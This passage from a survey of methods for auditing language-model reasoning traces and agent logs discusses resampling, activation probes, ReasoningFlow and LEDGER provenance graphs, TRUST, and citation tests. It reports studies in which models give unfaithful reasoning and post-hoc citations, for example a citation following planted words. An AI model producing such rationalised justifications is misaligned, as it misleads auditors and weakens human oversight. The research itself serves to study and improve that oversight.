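In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to legal reasoning in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. They had Claude write 92 criminal cases and focused on 18 in which a model's verdict varied between attempts. Resampling again revealed sentences that strongly influenced the verdict, but in most of them the model was recalling facts of the case rather than planning or expressing doubt, perhaps because reaching a verdict depends more on weighing evidence than on choosing a method.

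JeaniceK and colleagues also measured links between sentences by deleting a sentence and checking how the model's predictions for later ones changed. Most strong links were between neighbours. In a drugs case, a sentence about the legal threshold of 28 grams had a marked effect on a sentence 16 places later, but both contained "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold, so the model may have been repeating a phrase. The same doubt applies to the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 in the bits trace, since both mention leading zeros, but not to the link between the calculation and its check.

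In the replication by JeaniceK and colleagues, the sentences that scored highest on one measure rarely scored highest on another. They contrast this with high correlations in *Thought Anchors*, but the average correlation there was about 0.20, so the results may not differ much. The replication also used different models for different measures and compared the scores only by eye. It is better evidence that the type of anchor depends on the task than that the measures disagree.

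### Predicting importance without resampling

Resampling is needed because a sentence's wording does not show how important it is. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. A sentence in which the model suspects an error in the problem setup does not change its chance of reaching its final answer, but a similar sentence in which it suspects the coordinates of point A raises that chance from about 52% to 94%.

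They trained language models to pick out consequential steps from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better model ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with only 8–16% in traces with correct answers.

Internal activity seems more informative. According to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 conference paper, simple probes on a model's hidden states can predict the importance scores that resampling produces, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The paper interprets this as evidence that the scores reflect the model's real computation rather than how researchers measure it. That does not quite follow, because Bogdan and colleagues could read a sentence's type from the hidden states fairly well, so a probe might predict the scores well just by recognising planning sentences.

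*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this concern. The paper's probes distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy in five models, even before the model had written the later steps. A classifier that used surface features, including the type of step, did substantially worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

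However, they define importance differently. They delete as many steps as they can while the model still gives the correct answer, testing this by forcing an answer from the remaining steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also measure the model's answer at the end of each step. They find that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that stopping there can shorten traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

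Forced answers suit that purpose because they show when the model has enough to answer, but they understate the importance of the plans that got it there. In the bits trace, for example, one could probably delete sentence 13, keep the arithmetic that followed from it, and still get 19.

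## ReasoningFlow: graphs read from the text of a trace

An auditor who cannot rerun the model can read its trace and draw the dependencies between its steps, or have a language model do so. These graphs take much less computation than resampling, and they work even for models whose internals a company keeps private. But they record a reader's interpretation, which may be inaccurate or may not match what the model did.

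### Premise links

The simplest text-derived graphs contain one kind of arrow, from a premise to the step that uses it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of statements that is enough for a reader to check the step, but no longer enough if any of them is removed. A trace with these links is called a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). In the pens example, step 3 is a premise of step 4, but steps 1 and 2 are not.

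A language model builds the graph by reading the question and the trace up to each step, then listing that step's premises. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on four collections of mathematics problems, using links from OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 annotations and disagreed with four. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96% of the reference premises in each collection, but only 70–81% of the premises it listed were in the reference. Mukherjee and colleagues worry less about extra links than missing ones, because an unnecessary premise doesn't stop anyone from checking a step, but extra links are the more serious mistake in an audit, for the reasons given in the first section.

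Premise links also help to classify errors. Step 2 of the pens example adds correctly but starts from a wrong number. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. To find such errors, a model checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against its premises. A program then follows the links and marks every valid step that has a wrong premise. In failed solutions to school-level problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of accumulation errors when it read the whole trace and 58% with premise links. Its accuracy on other errors rose from 61% to 75%.

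False alarms also increased. In the same traces, accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%, and in successful solutions to competition problems it fell from 96% to 78%. The two procedures also differed in how they divided the task. The model that read the whole trace chose among four labels at once, while the other procedure used separate questions about arithmetic and logic. Some of the improvement may come from splitting up the task.

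### Labels for plans, doubts and corrections

Premise links work well for tidy solutions, but reasoning models also write plans, doubts and corrections. ReasoningFlow, a scheme from the University of Illinois, has labels for all of these. Jinu Lee and colleagues released the first version in June 2025, with 30 traces they had annotated by hand. In June 2026 they released a revised scheme and a much larger study under the same name.

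A node is usually a sentence. Annotators split a sentence when its parts have different functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", where a plan follows a calculation. There are eight node types. Reasoning covers statements derived from earlier nodes, Planning covers plans for what comes next, and Reflection covers comments on what came before. The other five are Fact (outside knowledge), Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion (a proposed answer). The user's question has its own label, Context.

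The 14 edge types fall into four groups:

| Group | Edge types | What the later node does |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | Follows from the earlier node, carries out its plan, repeats it, adds detail or gives an example |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | Sets out a next step, a check, a smaller plan or an alternative |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | Approves of the earlier node, rejects it or expresses doubt |
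| Validate | support, attack | Reaches the same claim independently, or contradicts it |

All edges run from an earlier node to a later one, because a model can use only the text it has already written. Links in ordinary prose can also run backwards, since a writer may state a claim before giving the reasons. If a sentence puts its conclusion before the reason, annotators keep it as one node. Edges may cross, unlike those in the tree diagrams that linguists often use for the structure of texts. Removing all the crossings would mean deleting about 43% of the edges.

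Two rules determine which earlier nodes to link to a new node. The first version of the scheme requires the linked nodes to explain every pronoun and symbol in the new node, so that a reader can judge it from those nodes alone. In the current version, if the model has repeated a premise, the arrow starts from the original statement.

One excerpt in the 2026 paper comes from a chemistry trace. The model is working out the mass of an ethoxy group, OCH2CH3, and corrects itself. The annotation guide's definitions give these labels:

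| Node | Text | Type | Arrows from earlier nodes in the excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "OCH2CH3 would be 16 + 13 = 31?" | Reasoning | |
| 2 | "Wait, molecular weight calculation:" | Planning | verify, from 1 |
| 3 | "So OCH2CH3 is 16 + 29 = 45." | Reasoning | execute, from 2; attack, from 1 |
| 4 | "So answer would be A: C6H10O2." | Conclusion | infer, from 3 |

The attack edge records that node 3 corrects node 1. Node 1 prompts a check but is not a premise of the answer. A ReasoningFlow graph of the pens trace would have the same kind of edge from step 1 to step 3, and the graph in the first section had no such edge.

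### How reliable the edges are

Four of the researchers annotated 31 mathematics, physics and chemistry traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two working separately on each trace. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for edges (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But all four belonged to the team that designed the scheme, and both annotators of a trace started from the same division into nodes, so outsiders would probably agree less.

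For the larger dataset, Google's Gemini models annotated 1,260 traces (about 248,000 steps) from five language models. The traces cover competition mathematics problems (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and debate questions. Gemini 3 Flash divided the text into nodes and labelled them. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked each node's predecessors and the edge types, one node at a time.

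On the hand-annotated traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro's edges had an F1 score of 0.646. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's edges that the annotators also drew) with recall (the share of the annotators' edges that the model found). If precision and recall were equal, about 35% of the model's edges would be wrong, and it would miss about 35% of the annotators' edges. An edge between the right nodes counts as wrong if it has the wrong type, so the score for connections alone should be somewhat higher.

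*ReasoningFlow* also reports an edge score of 0.869 from a different check, in which one person corrected the machine's graphs for 30 traces and the originals were compared with the corrected versions. People who edit a graph tend to leave any defensible edge alone, even where they would have drawn a different one. They can also easily overlook a missing edge, since a trace with 200 nodes has 19,900 pairs to consider. The researchers expect that annotating from scratch would give a lower score. The true accuracy is likely to lie between the two scores, because the lower one counts some reasonable differences of opinion as mistakes and the higher one probably misses some real mistakes.

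Annotation quality also varies within the dataset. After repeated technical failures, Gemini 3 Flash, which has an edge score of 0.583, annotated 289 of the 1,260 traces by itself. These traces were probably the longest, since they took more than five times as many input tokens per trace as the others.

An annotator could give each edge a confidence score. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* prompts a model to score an edge 1.0 when a step plainly applies a premise, to score it lower when the link is only implied, and to omit edges below 0.3. ReasoningFlow's prompt requests only the edge and its type, so a reader cannot tell which edges are firm and which are guesses.

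### What happened to the errors

Because the graphs show the premises of each step, the researchers could trace where mistakes led. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each Reasoning node in the mathematics and science traces was correct, given the nodes up to two arrows away. The researchers then checked whether each error fed into a final answer. Across the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors were not connected to a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one.

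These figures match an average that gives equal weight to six combinations of model and dataset, although one contains 61 errors and another 3,398. Counting every error equally gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The results also differ between models:

| Model | Errors, AIME | Not connected | Errors, GPQA | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 3,398 | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 2,928 | 86.4% |
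| GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 1,409 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | 83 | 33.7% | 438 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 200 | 90.0% | 405 | 28.9% |

On the science questions, most errors by the two ordinary models did feed into an answer. Reasoning models write much more, abandon much of it, and catch mistakes along the way. On average, they checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and complete answers 6.1 times. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were correct.

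A tool that flags every error would therefore mostly flag errors that the answer does not depend on. In QwQ's science traces, it would raise about 17 flags per trace, of which about two would mark errors that contributed to a wrong answer. Some flags would also be mistaken. When the researchers checked 153 of Gemini's error flags, 61% marked clear errors, 19% marked errors to some extent, and 20% marked steps that were not errors. Process reward models, which score a trace step by step, placed between 24% and 51% of their flags on plans and reflections, which make no claim that could be wrong. A tool should also not treat the deliberately false statements in a proof by contradiction as errors.

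Ranking errors by whether they lead to the answer would be more useful, but the tool should still show the rest. A model might miscalculate, give up a sound method because of the bad result, and then answer wrongly by another method. The graph would contain no path of premises from the miscalculation to the answer, yet without the miscalculation the answer might have been right. Errors that lead to a correct answer also matter, because the same flawed argument may produce a wrong answer to another question.

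These results depend on the annotated edges. One missing edge can disconnect an error from the answer, so an annotator that misses edges will overstate the share of harmless errors. An annotator that found 90% of the edges would find every edge in a chain of five only 59% of the time, although some errors have more than one path to the answer.

The researchers examined 30 unconnected errors by hand. In three cases, the annotator had missed an edge that mattered. In the others, the model had changed strategy (12), corrected itself (10), rejected an assumption (3) or mentioned an irrelevant fact (2). If three in 30 is typical, the unconnected share falls from 79.6% to about 72%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of missed edges could be as high as 27%, which would reduce the share to about 58%.

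When a second annotator, GPT-5.1, labeled DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of errors unconnected to the answer was similar, at 89.7% instead of 89.3%. But the share that fed a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that fed a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most errors don't feed into the answer, but the split among the rest is uncertain. The deletion experiment by Liu, Zhang and Lei in the first section supports the main finding, since removing steps that did not lead to the answer rarely changed accuracy much.

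### Text-derived edges and causal scores

The researchers also compared their graphs with attention suppression, the method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to an earlier step and measures how the model's predictions for later steps change. They calculated these scores for traces from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, then tested whether high-scoring pairs were the ones joined by an edge in the graph. The scores predicted edges better than chance, but no better than a rule that ignores the content and links each node to the few just before it.

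They then examined 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no edge in *ReasoningFlow*. The annotator had made a mistake in seven. In the other 23, the two nodes were unconnected in the text or connected only through other nodes, so annotation errors explain only part of the mismatch.

One possible explanation is that the text is unfaithful, meaning that the written argument is not the one that produced the answer. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because attention suppression may be a poor measure of causal influence and, as the previous section showed, agrees only weakly with resampling. The researchers also cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who trained classifiers on hidden states to recover the premise links in artificial logic problems. Models may therefore represent such links in a form that blocking attention does not reveal.

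The two methods also measure different relations, so some disagreement would remain even with a faithful trace and a perfect causal measure. Suppose a model calculates 72, repeats it ten lines later and then adds 5. ReasoningFlow's rule connects the addition to the original 72, but the model may read the number from the later copy, so blocking the original would change little. Blocking a node can also change the wording of a later one without changing its content. And a positive edge means that one node expresses approval of another, whether or not the model needed the earlier node to write the later one.

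This difference probably accounts for much of the mismatch, but the experiment cannot show how much. A better test would use only infer edges and compare pairs of steps that are equally far apart. It could also change a premise and check whether the later step changes to match, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with invented names. For now, a text-derived edge gives an auditor a reason to test for a causal link but does not establish one.

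### Diagnosing failures from the graph

Researchers have also used text-derived graphs to find out why models fail. In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept mathematics problems in English and varied only the language of the reasoning trace. Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% of medium-difficulty problems when it reasoned in English, but an average of 2.0% when it reasoned in Swahili or Telugu.

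To see what went wrong, they had one model write five English solutions to each problem and another turn each solution into a graph of the required equations and intermediate results. The second model then compared each trace with these graphs. They report three measures, here for Qwen3-4B on the same problems:

| Language of the trace | Required results established | Dependencies preserved | Harmful mathematical moves |
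|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 68% | 4% |
| French | 74% | 61% | 7% |
| Swahili | 12% | 4% | 69% |

In one Swahili trace, the model had to take a quarter of 1,000 and then a third of the remainder. It never calculated the remainder, 750, and instead took a third of 250. The graph shows this as a missing result followed by a wrong dependency. The second measure is less informative than it looks because it counts a dependency as lost whenever either of its two results is missing.

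In a human check of 240 items, 96.5% of the edges in the reference graphs were judged valid. This is far higher than the edge scores for ReasoningFlow, partly because a clean solution is easier to annotate than a long trace full of false starts. The check also covered only the edges present, so it didn't measure how many were missing.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two repairs on Swahili and Telugu traces. Restarting a trace when it began to repeat itself raised accuracy from 6.4% to 22.0%, and supplying formulas without the answer raised it to 14.0%. Counting a problem as solved if either of two generated traces was right gave only 10.4%. Almost all the gain from restarting was in Swahili, where accuracy rose from 4.8% to 35.2%. In Telugu it rose from 8.0% to 8.8%. Restarting also depends on detecting repeated text, not on the graph, so the gain does not show that the graph can direct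 a repair.

Liu and colleagues, whose shortcut-edge tests appear in the first section, use a graph to locate the fault in a single answer. They break a question into sub-questions, have Llama-3.1-70B answer each one ten times, and pass the different answers along the arrows to the next sub-question. This gives each node a confidence score. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate node with the lowest confidence was the first faulty one 70% of the time. However, the questions have only two to four steps, so a guess would often be right too.

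That result also relied on reference graphs, which an auditor would not have. Given the sub-questions and their answers, Llama-3.1-70B drew the arrows with an F1 score of 0.90. When it had to build the whole graph, it recovered only 61% of the dependencies, and 34% on four-step questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89%. On 446 questions where Llama's arrows differed from the reference, using its arrows lowered the score for final answers from 0.657 to 0.599. All these graphs had no loops and had a path from every node to the answer, so checking their form would not have caught the mistakes.

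*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses a neural network to predict whether a trace's final answer is right without using its text. The network receives only the position of each step, its connections and the types of the edges. On GPQA, its predictions were correct 64.8–70.5% of the time, depending on which model had written the traces. An earlier method that arranges the steps in a tree reached 62.9–68.2%, and a baseline that uses only trace length reached 57.6–65.9%, so length accounts for much of the signal.

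Even a modest predictor can help choose between answers. When the network picked one of five traces for each question in another test set, accuracy rose from an average of 43.2% to 54.5%. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, used a language model to compare graphs of correct solutions and trained a scoring model on 103,000 of its preferences. Choosing traces by this score improved results by up to 19.3%.

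Diagnosing a faulty trace is harder than selecting a good one. In correct traces, the network in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* relied most on early planning steps. In incorrect traces, it relied more on later steps that combined many threads of reasoning. These patterns explain the network's predictions but do not show that combining many threads caused the failure. A version trained to judge individual steps recognised about two thirds of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps with a clear internal error. An error such as 12 × 6 = 62 has the same arrows in the graph as the correct calculation, so a reader or a checking model still has to examine the step itself.

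## LEDGER: linking an agent's claims to its evidence

A model working as an agent runs commands, opens files, searches the web and exchanges messages, and the software around it records much of this. An auditor can also open the file the agent edited or rerun the test it reported as passed, whereas a plain reasoning trace provides only the model's text.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates what an agent reports from what the machine records. An agent's log of a shell command does not prove that the command ran, and the operating system's log of a changed file does not identify the agent responsible. The tool links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred and non-causal. The match can still be wrong if the monitor missed the real process. Monitoring made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

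### How LEDGER builds its graph

A log contains what happened but does not mark which events matter for a particular conclusion. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, try to solve this with a tool that runs alongside an unmodified agent and builds a graph in three layers:

1. Trace records hold the session's messages, tool calls and results. A program copies them from the transcript, so this layer involves no interpretation.
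2. Evidence nodes group these records into single pieces of work, such as a command with its output. Files, tables, plots and patches get nodes of their own, called artifacts.
3. Workflow nodes group the evidence nodes into phases, such as planning, inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

A second AI agent, the tracer, builds the upper two layers and draws the edges. It treats a final answer, an explicit finding or a status report as a claim. Kim and colleagues don't describe a step that splits a report into individual statements, so one claim node may cover several findings, some better supported than others.

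There are six types of edge. The examples below are illustrations based on one of the paper's two case studies, an analysis of air-quality data:

| Edge | Possible example |
|---|---|
| frames | The user's request sets the terms of the cleaning plan |
| uses | The script reads the data file |
| produces | The script creates a table of hourly averages |
| informs | A preview of the file shapes the cleaning plan |
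| checked_by | The agent inspects the finished table |
| supports | The table justifies the reported daily pattern |

Edges run forward in time, so an auditor follows them backwards from a claim. In the dashboard, the auditor can select a node to open the records and artifacts behind it. The auditor can also check the tracer's log to see whether the agent or the tracer caused a gap in the graph.

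### Following one claim to its source

In the air-quality study, the user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean a file of hourly sensor readings and describe the typical daily pattern of each main pollutant. Codex was running GPT-5.5. An auditor who starts from the reported pattern can trace it back as follows:

1. The claim rests on a written report, a table of hourly averages and a plot, which the agent previewed before answering.
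2. These came from the second run of a script. The first run had failed because the script needed an optional package that was not installed, and the graph links that failure to the patches that fixed it.
3. The script followed a cleaning plan, which the agent wrote after previewing the file, counting its rows and checking the last ones.
4. The trail ends at the original data file.

The auditor can now recompute one hourly average from the file, which is a much stronger check than rereading the agent's explanation. But the path alone does not show that the calculation was right. If the file marked missing readings as −200 and the script averaged them in, the pattern would be wrong but the graph would have the same arrows. LEDGER places a table of missing values beside the results, where an auditor might notice the problem.

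In the other case study, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how existing functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard and tested that too. The final code contains one function and the final message reports one passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

### What nobody has measured

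The paper evaluates LEDGER only on these two cases, with no baseline, no accuracy score for the edges and no human study. LEDGER's tracer has a similar job to the models that annotated traces for *ReasoningFlow*, and those models often drew different edges from the ones people drew. Kim and colleagues warn that the tracer's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and suggest rebuilding the graph of one session several times to see how much it changes. The tracer also identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so it could miss a file that a script opens if the file's name appears in neither.

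LEDGER avoids one source of error by taking completed subtasks from the session's records instead of relying on the working agent to report them. *Graph of Trace* (2026), which Kim and colleagues consider the closest earlier system, relies on the agent's own reports.

The closest evidence from human users comes from *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which tested a display that links claims in a model's answers to evidence in scientific papers. In the study, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited model-written text, once with this display and once with ordinary source citations. With the display, participants trusted the model less on average (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they kept about as much of its text. They also rated the display as less usable than the citations. The study did not measure whether participants caught more errors, so it cannot show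 whether such links improve an audit.

### TRUST: dividing a trace among auditors

LEDGER gives one reviewer a map of the whole session, whereas *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning trace among many auditors. A language model sorts the trace into a DAG with five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. In the pens example, the goal would be to count the pens, and 12 × 6 would be an operation. Programs check calculations, while language models and people check the parts that need judgement. The auditors vote on each piece, and a blockchain records the results. Each auditor receives only some of the pieces, which makes it harder to copy a company's model from its reasoning.

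An auditor who received only "62 + 5 = 67" would approve it. The expanded version, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), therefore marks every step that depends on a failed one as invalid. It also uses a medical example to show why the steps matter even when the answer is right. Two traces reach the same stroke-risk score, but one infers high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading the diagnosis in the patient's notes.

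The 2025 paper reports these tests:

| Test | TRUST | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 annotated traces | 72.4% accuracy | 68.7% for a majority vote of models |
| The same traces, with 20% of votes flipped | 63.4% | 61.4% for a majority vote |
| 200 questions, testing for bias | 34.1% | 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone |
| 10 school-level problems, with human auditors | F1 of 0.89 | 0.77 for people alone |

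Huang and colleagues write that TRUST's advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but in their figures it shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0. In the bias test, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44.4 percentage points more often than another model's. TRUST is meant to prevent such favouritism, but its accuracy was much lower. It still beat the other group votes.

The human test involved 15 doctoral students in computer science, though the 2026 version reports the same scores with 30 participants. Cutting the traces at random or into fixed lengths reduced the F1 score to 0.40, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence for the hierarchical graph. But those variants relied on GPT-OSS-20B, so the difference may partly reflect which model did the checking. The test included only ten problems, so it provides little evidence about longer traces.

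The 2026 version also covers multi-agent systems, using their logs to build what it calls causal interaction graphs. It reports finding the root cause of a failure 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods. When agents write a report together, a claim can lose its source as one agent summarises another's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each unsupported sentence in such a report to the agent that introduced the fault.

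### Hiding the cited passage

In February 2026, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, proposed a direct test of whether a citation supports a step. A model writes its reasoning as separate claims, each with a confidence and the passages it cites. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the claim follows from the text, first with everything visible and then with the cited passages blanked out. The test compares two KL divergences, the measure introduced with thought anchors:

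required support = KL(claimed confidence ‖ probability with the passages hidden)

observed support = KL(probability with everything visible ‖ probability with the passages hidden)

Suppose the model claims 90% confidence, and the verifier's estimate falls from 95% to 10% when the passages are removed. The observed support is 1.99 nats, which exceeds the required 1.76, so the step passes. If the estimate falls only to 94%, the observed support is 0.001 nats, below the required 0.012, and the test flags the step.

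The formula doesn't distinguish between a passage that raises the estimate and one that lowers it. If seeing a passage lowered the estimate from 50% to 5%, the step would still pass, with 0.49 nats observed and 0.37 required. The verifier also labels steps that the text contradicts, which should catch such cases.

Karim and colleagues tested whether answers with passing traces were more often correct, using a fixed confidence of 75%. The first task was to recall a value from earlier in a long prompt, and the second used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test:

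| Task | Traces that passed | Correct if passed | Correct if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 1,024 tokens of filler | 54.8% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Recall, 2,048 tokens of filler | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
| QuALITY | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

Passing the test is a useful sign that an answer is right, but failing it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On QuALITY, the test flagged almost four in five traces, and most of the flagged traces had correct answers. The test also measures how hiding a passage affects the verifier, not the model that wrote the claim. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass with a justification it made up afterwards.

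### A document read is not always a document used

Suppose a shop asks an agent how many pens are in stock. The agent opens a stock file listing 12 boxes of 6 pens and 5 loose ones, and an invoice that gives a total of 77. The agent calculates 77 from the stock file but cites the invoice.

| | Stock file | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open it before answering? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent cite it? | No | Yes |
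| Does it support the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent use it to reach the answer? | Yes | No |

The first row is recorded provenance, which a log can establish. A graph like LEDGER's could reasonably include a "supports" edge from the invoice to the answer, even though the agent didn't use the invoice to reach it. The evidence-hiding test would probably flag the citation, because the verifier could still work out 77 from the stock file. But it would also flag an honest citation of the stock file, because the invoice would remain visible.

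*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent records, distinguishes links that software records, links that a person or model infers later, and links that the agent declares. A citation is a declared link, the weakest of the three. The survey notes that a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but cannot show that the outcome would have differed without that message.

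Testing causal dependence requires changing the evidence and running the agent again. Deleting the invoice would leave the answer at 77, but so might deleting the stock file, because the agent could fall back on the invoice. Changing a number is more informative. Changing the stock file to 13 boxes should change the answer to 83, while changing the invoice total should leave it at 77, unless the agent notices that the two disagree.

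Real models do attach citations in this way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that names the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, not from the retrieved document it cites. The citation is still correct because the document happens to agree.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a model's citation can be only loosely connected to its answer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

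The citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful overall. These figures measure how often a few words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

A document can also matter without supporting the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage names her as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party, and the agent needs the name to know whom to search for next. A later passage about her party is good evidence, but removing it changes nothing if the agent has already read that she is a Republican. An auditor who follows only the "supports"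 edges could miss the passage that made the search possible.

They deleted one document at a time from an agent's searches and reran the rest, collecting 23,322 observations. The median effect on the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches was zero. How much a document helped a fresh reader had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the agent needed it. But deleting a document slightly improved the answers on average, so some individual effects may be noise from rerunning the agent with a different prompt.

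*ReplayRCA* (2026) handles this with a placebo. It replaces one of the agent's actions and lets the agent continue, then does the same with the original action put back. Only the difference between the two runs counts as an effect of the change.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving AI agents, is similarly strict about its graph. It stores an agent's account of its own reasoning as a document with no causal edges, and accepts a causal claim as evidence only after an experiment that removes the supposed cause. Because these experiments are resource-intensive, it uses attention or attribution scores, where available, to choose which links to test.

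## Cycles, revisions and unstated steps

In every graph described so far, the arrows run from earlier text, evidence or activity to later. This matches the order in which a model writes, but models also correct earlier steps, use an answer to confirm the assumption behind it, and leave steps out. How much of this a graph can show depends largely on what its nodes represent.

### Utterances and claims

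In the pens graph from the first section, each step is an utterance, something the model wrote at a particular point. Step 3 ("wait, 12 × 6 = 72") only comments on step 1, so the arrow between them (an "attack" edge in ReasoningFlow) still runs forward. A graph of utterances never contains a cycle because every arrow runs from an earlier utterance to a later one.

The nodes can also be claims, such as "the number of boxed pens" and "the total". This gives a smaller graph, with five nodes instead of eight and only four arrows. But step 3 changes the number of boxed pens from 62 to 72, and step 4 changes the total from 67 to 77. The finished graph contains only the correct numbers, so an auditor couldn't tell from it that the model had made a mistake.

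The history of a revision is useful evidence. In the traces *ReasoningFlow* covers, about 20% of corrected steps fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the steps they replaced. The models' comments on steps were also informative, but a graph of claims cannot represent them. Steps the reasoning models approved of were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they rejected.

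One repair is to give each claim a new node whenever its value changes. The pens graph then has two versions of the boxed pens (62, then 72) and two of the total. An extra arrow marks which version replaced which. The full graph has seven nodes and ten arrows.

Versions also help diagnose a half-finished correction. Suppose the model had corrected 62 to 72 but answered 67 without redoing the addition. With overwriting, the graph would show 72 and 5 leading to 67, which looks like an error in addition. With versions, the 67 still depends on the outdated 62, so the debugger can see that the model needs to repeat the addition.

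Each revised or recalculated result adds a node, so the graph's growth depends on how much the model recalculates after a revision. Suppose a calculation has 20 results in a chain and the model revises the first one five times. If it recalculates all the later results each time, the graph grows from 20 nodes to 120. If it recalculates only the second result each time, the graph grows to 30.

Real traces are already large. In *ReasoningFlow*, QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics averaged 456 nodes. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a scoring model on comparisons between graphs, shrink their graphs by merging each unbranched run of steps into one node. On the pens trace, this would probably leave one node for steps 1 and 2 and another for steps 3 and 4. Both attempts would remain visible, but an auditor could no longer see which step of the failed attempt contained the slip. Zhang and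 colleagues also keep prompts short by letting a new step attach only to the current branch or to a few endpoints of other branches. A correction to the middle of an abandoned branch may therefore have no arrow from the step it corrects.

### Circular support

Claims can form real cycles. A shopkeeper might trust an invoice because it matches the stock count, and trust the stock count because it matches the invoice.

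Checking an answer can also create a cycle. Suppose the pens question had not given the number of pens in a box. The model assumes 6 and gets 77. It then calculates (77 − 5) ÷ 12 = 6 and concludes that 6 was right. This check would succeed for any assumed number. With 8 pens in a box, the total would be 101, and (101 − 5) ÷ 12 = 8.

The same calculation is a good check when the question does give the 6, because it then compares the result with a number the model did not generate. With the wrong total from step 2, the calculation gives (67 − 5) ÷ 12, or about 5.2 instead of 6, which reveals the error.

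In a graph of claims, the circular version has an arrow from "6 pens in a box" to the total and another one back. Unrolling the graph in time, so that each utterance has its own node, removes the loop. The assumed 6 leads to 77, and 77 leads to a confirmed 6. The confirmed 6 then looks properly supported, although its support includes the same claim in an earlier node.

An auditor can look for circular reasoning by merging nodes that make the same claim and checking the resulting graph for loops. Merging requires deciding when two sentences make the same claim, and some loops are harmless. For example, a model that repeatedly improves an estimate returns to the same quantity with a different value each time.

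Repeated confirmation of an answer is especially suspect. Earlier studies cited in *ReasoningFlow* found that models checking a complete solution mostly restate their original answer, whether or not it is correct. If an annotator links these restatements with "support" edges, which ReasoningFlow reserves for independent derivations, one argument will look like several.

### Truth maintenance

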